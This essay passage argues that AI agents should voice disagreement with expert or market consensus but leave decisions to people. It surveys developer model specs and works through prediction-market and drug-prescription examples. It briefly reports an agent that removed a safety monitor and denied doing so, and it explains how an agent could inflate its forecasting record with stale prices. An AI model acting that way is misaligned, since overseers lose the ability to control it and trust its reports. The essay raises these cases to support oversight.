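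Anthropic is the most explicit about belief. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude, the company's model, should match its confidence to the evidence even when that puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. Part of the reason is that people need to be able to trust what increasingly capable AIs tell them (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

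Claude has much less freedom in what it does than in what it believes. Askell and colleagues want a very strong default toward conventional, expected behavior, because a model often lacks context, can't always check what people tell it, and may be the target of deliberate deception. If Claude thinks an instruction is wrong, it should raise the concern or decline to continue, not take drastic action alone. It should also put human oversight ahead of its other values "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", because imperfect training may have given it mistaken views that neither it nor anyone else has noticed. This means Claude must not undermine people with a proper role in checking AI systems, for example when they tell it to stop, but it doesn't have to do whatever a user says.

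OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both.

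Under OpenAI's Model Spec, GPT may disagree openly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the position as warning the human and then letting the human go ahead. For example, GPT can tell a user who is about to send an angry email that she might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. It must also accept correction and shutdown, flag its disagreements, and not get around a prohibition by delegating the act. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

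OpenAI's main reason differs from Anthropic's. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions that seemed good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone. That argument would still apply to a model that never made mistakes. The user has a right to send her angry email even if GPT can accurately predict that she will regret it. Anthropic's argument depends much more on the chance that the model is wrong, and Askell and colleagues tie it to the current period of AI development.

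Microsoft's draft code of conduct is stricter, requiring a model that thinks a rule is mistaken to fail the task rather than work around the rule. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and will guide model development from 2027.

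xAI gave its model Grok the bluntest instruction to distrust a consensus. The prompts it published in May 2025 described Grok as extremely skeptical and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Two months later, users noticed Grok 4 searching for Elon Musk's posts before it answered contested questions. xAI then told the model to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, the company or earlier versions of Grok. These instructions are old, and they governed a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's actions. Still, a model that had orders not to defer to one group had apparently started deferring to its owner.

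### Do the models comply?

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic has an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence. A set of outside notes, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, divides it into seven themes, including honesty and avoiding harm.

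*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents, with the developers' own models as judges. Compliance differed by up to 20 percent between companies. The test is easy to repeat, but a judge may share the blind spots of a model from the same company, and the models used are now old.

None of this shows whether a model that disagrees with experts will both say so and leave the decision to the person in charge. A test could give an agent strong evidence against an expert panel's advice and the ability to change a prescription, then score its report and its action separately. The agent would fail on the report if it followed the panel without voicing its disagreement, and on the action if it changed the prescription itself.

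### Deferring about facts and deferring to authority

Suppose the manager from the database example tells the agent, "Nobody has used that database since March." Her statement is evidence, and the agent should weigh it by how often she is right about such things. If she says, "Don't delete it," she has made a decision, and the agent should leave the database alone even if it still thinks deletion is safe.

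| | Deferring about a fact | Deferring to authority |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent changes | Its final estimate | What it does |
| Why | The other person or group is probably more accurate | The other person has the right to decide |
| What would end it | A record showing that the agent is more accurate | An order outside that person's role |

The manager's "Don't delete it" is an order, but it also suggests that she knows of someone who needs the data. In the off-switch game, that information is the agent's only reason to obey, so it has no reason to stop for a manager who errs too often. An agent that respects her authority stops anyway, which protects the company when the agent has wrongly concluded that she is unreliable.

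Confusing the two kinds of deference can also distort what an agent reports. If an agent lowers its estimate from 70% because its employer hopes the answer is 55%, it has treated her authority as evidence about the event. Under OpenAI's rule on objectivity, a user can ask GPT to argue for one side, but GPT should not infer that request from what she seems to want to hear.

The opposite mistake is to think that being more accurate gives an agent the right to decide. Even if an agent were better than every doctor in the hospital at predicting which drug will work, the treating doctor would still be responsible for the patient, who may care more about side effects than about the outcome the agent predicts. The doctor can reject the agent's advice, but her authority doesn't change what the newer trials found, and the agent shouldn't misreport their results.

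### A procedure in seven steps

The steps below combine the formal results on disagreement and betting with the developers' rules about authority. Nobody has tested the steps as a whole.

1. **Record the independent estimate first.** Write down the probability, the evidence and the time before looking at the consensus. If the agent has already seen the price, mark the estimate as contaminated and leave it out of the record.
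2. **Name what the consensus lacks.** This can be a fact, or an analysis that few others are likely to have done. Look for signs that people already know it, such as a price jump on the day a document came out. If the agent can't name anything, it should adopt the consensus.
3. **Set the own weight from measured results on similar questions.** Until it has a record, an agent should use a weight of zero for anything with a real stake and practice on questions without one.
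4. **Size the commitment by what is left of the edge.** Use the final estimate, subtract fees, and allow for what the other side may know. Don't shrink the stake a second time for doubts that the final estimate already includes.
5. **Raise the bar for acts that nobody can undo, or that others could also have taken.** Get permission for irreversible acts however confident the agent is, and treat the consequences as real even if the situation looks like a test.
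6. **Report the disagreement even when not acting on it.** Give the independent estimate, the consensus and the final estimate separately, along with the evidence.
7. **Score the outcome and revise the weight.** Include the questions on which the agent took no action.

Steps 1, 6 and 7 apply to every question. The others can end early, and they often should.

### The 55-cent contract

The agent writes down 70% and then looks up the price. If the price jumped when the regulatory filing came out, and the agent has no other evidence, it should adopt 55%, buy nothing and tell its user why.

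Suppose instead that the price didn't move that day, so the agent can't tell whether the traders missed the filing. It turns to its record of 1,000 separate events. Its average Brier score is 0.21, the market's is 0.20, and the average squared difference between their forecasts is 0.03. The formula for the own weight gives

w = 1/2 − (0.21 − 0.20) / (2 × 0.03) = 1/3

so the final estimate is 60%. The agent is slightly less accurate than the market, but mixing the two at this weight would have scored 0.197, better than either alone. The weight is uncertain even after 1,000 events. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.5, which puts the final estimate anywhere between about 57% and 62.5%. With 200 events, the interval would reach zero.

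The agent has $1,000 and bids 55 cents per contract, plus a 1-cent fee. It suspects that one trader in ten knows the outcome, so a filled bid is weak evidence that the contract will lose. The agent's record doesn't account for this because it covers every question, not just those on which someone accepted its bid.

| Adjustment | Probability | Cost per contract | Full Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|
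| None | 70% | 55¢ | $333 |
| Own weight of 1/3 | 60% | 55¢ | $111 |
| Fee | 60% | 56¢ | $91 |
| One trader in ten knows the outcome | 57.4% | 56¢ | $33 |

For $33 the agent can buy 59 contracts, with an expected profit of about 85 cents, so a disagreement of 15 percentage points yields a trade barely worth placing. The agent's report may be more useful to the user than the trade, provided it mentions that the agent can't tell whether traders have seen the filing. If she knows they have, she can stop the agent from making a bad trade.

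After the contract resolves, the agent adds the result to its record. If the event happened, the weight it gives its own estimate rises from 0.333 to 0.335. If not, the weight falls to 0.330. An agent that changed the weight much more than this after one contract would be reacting to luck.

The agent could improve the procedure by keeping separate records for questions where the price reacted to its evidence and questions where it didn't. Its weight of one third is an average over both groups, and is probably too high for the first and too low for the second. But splitting the record leaves fewer events in each part, so a new agent should wait until it has a longer record.

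### Drug B

The hospital's agent records a 70% probability that drug B works better than drug A for patients over eighty. It should make this claim specific enough to check, for example by predicting that these patients will be readmitted to hospital less often within six months on drug B than on drug A.

The panel may lack the newer trials and any separate analysis of this age group.

The panel gave no probability, so the agent has to guess one. Suppose it guesses that the specialists would put the chance that drug B is better for these patients between 20% and 45%. The agent has a short record on medical questions, so it gives its own estimate a weight of 0.3. Its final estimate is then between 35% and 52.5%.

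The range is wide, but every number in it, like the agent's own 70%, is above the 3% needed to justify telling the pharmacist and below the 90% needed to justify switching the drug. So the agent doesn't need a better estimate of the panel's confidence. It would do better to find out whether the trials enrolled patients like the hospital's own.

If the pharmacist's review raises the estimate to 95%, which is past the threshold, the agent can recommend the change more strongly, but the doctor still decides. If a thousand hospitals run the same model, one report to the panel would be better than a thousand separate recommendations, which the panel might mistake for independent opinions.

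Scoring takes longer here because the readmission figures may take a year to arrive. They will also be hard to interpret if doctors give drug B mainly to healthier patients. The shortcut of scoring the agent on whether the panel later changes its advice would teach it to predict the panel, rather than what happens to patients.

### Does it protect mistaken majorities?

When an agent is right and the consensus is wrong, this procedure will often make the agent do too little. If the true chance of the event was 70%, the agent's 59 contracts earn about $8 on average. A full Kelly stake on its own estimate, after the fee, would have earned about $80. In medicine, patients stay on the worse drug while the panel decides.

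Part of the reply is that the agent keeps voicing its disagreement. The bar for reporting is low, others can check its evidence, and a record of correct dissent will give its views more weight. The procedure doesn't hold back a dissenter who can prove the point, as the AI systems that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis did.

The reply fails when the people who receive the agent's reports are mistaken and also judge whether the agent was right. They record its correct reports as errors and give its next one less weight. An outside measure such as readmissions would correct the record, but many moral and political questions have no such measure. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine human oversight even where this seems to conflict with its other values. This is defensible while nobody can verify a model's values, but it does not help the people a mistaken majority is harming.

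### What if the question comes up only once?

The procedure relies on an agent's track record, and no agent has one for unprecedented treaties or new diseases. An agent's record on similar questions can substitute, but someone has to decide which questions are similar. For example, an agent's belief might deserve a weight of one third on economic questions and none on diplomatic ones. A treaty on trade in computer chips could count as either, so the classification determines whether the agent's belief gets any weight.

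A small group of close matches doesn't solve this. With 30 past events and the same typical disagreement as before, the 95% interval extends about 0.9 on either side of the estimated weight. The full interval is wider than the range from zero to one, so the record provides almost no information about the weight.

Breaking the question into parts can help. The chance of a treaty depends on whether the governments will meet, whether they will publish a draft, and whether a legislature will ratify it, and agents have track records on questions like these. The agent still has to judge how the parts fit together, and it may get that wrong. For a truly new question, no reply is adequate. The best the agent can do is give a range, explain what it depends on, and let someone with authority over the decision choose how much risk to take.

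### Can an agent game its own record?

If a better forecasting record gives an agent more freedom to act, the agent has a reason to improve its record without improving its forecasts. Suppose it makes 100 forecasts of its own, with an average Brier score 0.01 worse than the market's, and copies the market price on 900 other questions. Its average over all 1,000 is only 0.001 worse than the market's, so it looks nearly as accurate.

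An agent can't change its own weight with this trick. Copying the price adds nothing to the gap between the two scores or to the squared difference between the forecasts, so both averages shrink by the same factor and the weight remains one third. This is a good reason to judge an agent by its weight as well as its score.

Old prices are a bigger problem. Suppose the agent adds 50 forecasts to its record of 1,000, each made after news had settled the question but compared with an earlier price of 55 cents. It says 100% each time and is always right. Its weight rises from 0.33 to 0.50, although its only advantage was seeing news that came out after the price was recorded. The operator can prevent this by choosing the questions, recording the price at the moment of each forecast, and keeping the log where the agent can't edit it. An agent's own account of what it did isn't enough, as shown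 by the one that removed OpenAI's safety monitor and denied it.

Those measures protect the log, but no forecasting record can rule out that an agent will forecast honestly on a thousand scored questions and mislead its user on the one that matters. An agent should therefore still need permission for irreversible acts, even as its record improves.

### When people start deferring to the AI

An agent with an excellent record will attract followers, whose opinions then become part of the consensus it checks itself against. Suppose traders who hold 40% of the money in a market adopt the agent's probability estimate of 70%, while the rest independently estimate 45%. If the price is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, it is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 45, or 55 cents.

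The agent sees a price of 55 cents, gives its own estimate of 70% a weight of one third, and arrives at 60%, so it buys. But two fifths of the apparent consensus behind that price is the agent's own opinion. The people who reached a view separately put the probability at 45%. If the agent had compared its estimate only with theirs, it would have arrived at 0.70/3 + 0.45 × 2/3, or about 53%, which is too low to justify buying at 55 cents.

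Operators can slow people's adoption of an agent's views. An agent could ask a doctor for her estimate before showing its own, or present the trials before its conclusion. OpenAI's Spec makes human agency one of its five values and says GPT should strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Good records of who reached a view independently would also let the agent measure the consensus without counting people who followed its lead, though it usually can't identify them in an anonymous market.

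If the agent really is more accurate, each doctor may do better for her own patients by following it than by spending an hour on the trials. But if all of them do so, nobody is left to notice when the agent is wrong, and their agreement adds no evidence that it is right. A hospital could pay some doctors to keep making independent judgments, even when those judgments are usually worse. That would preserve a check on the agent, but some of today's patients would get worse care for the sake of later ones, and the procedure offers no way to decide how much worse is acceptable.
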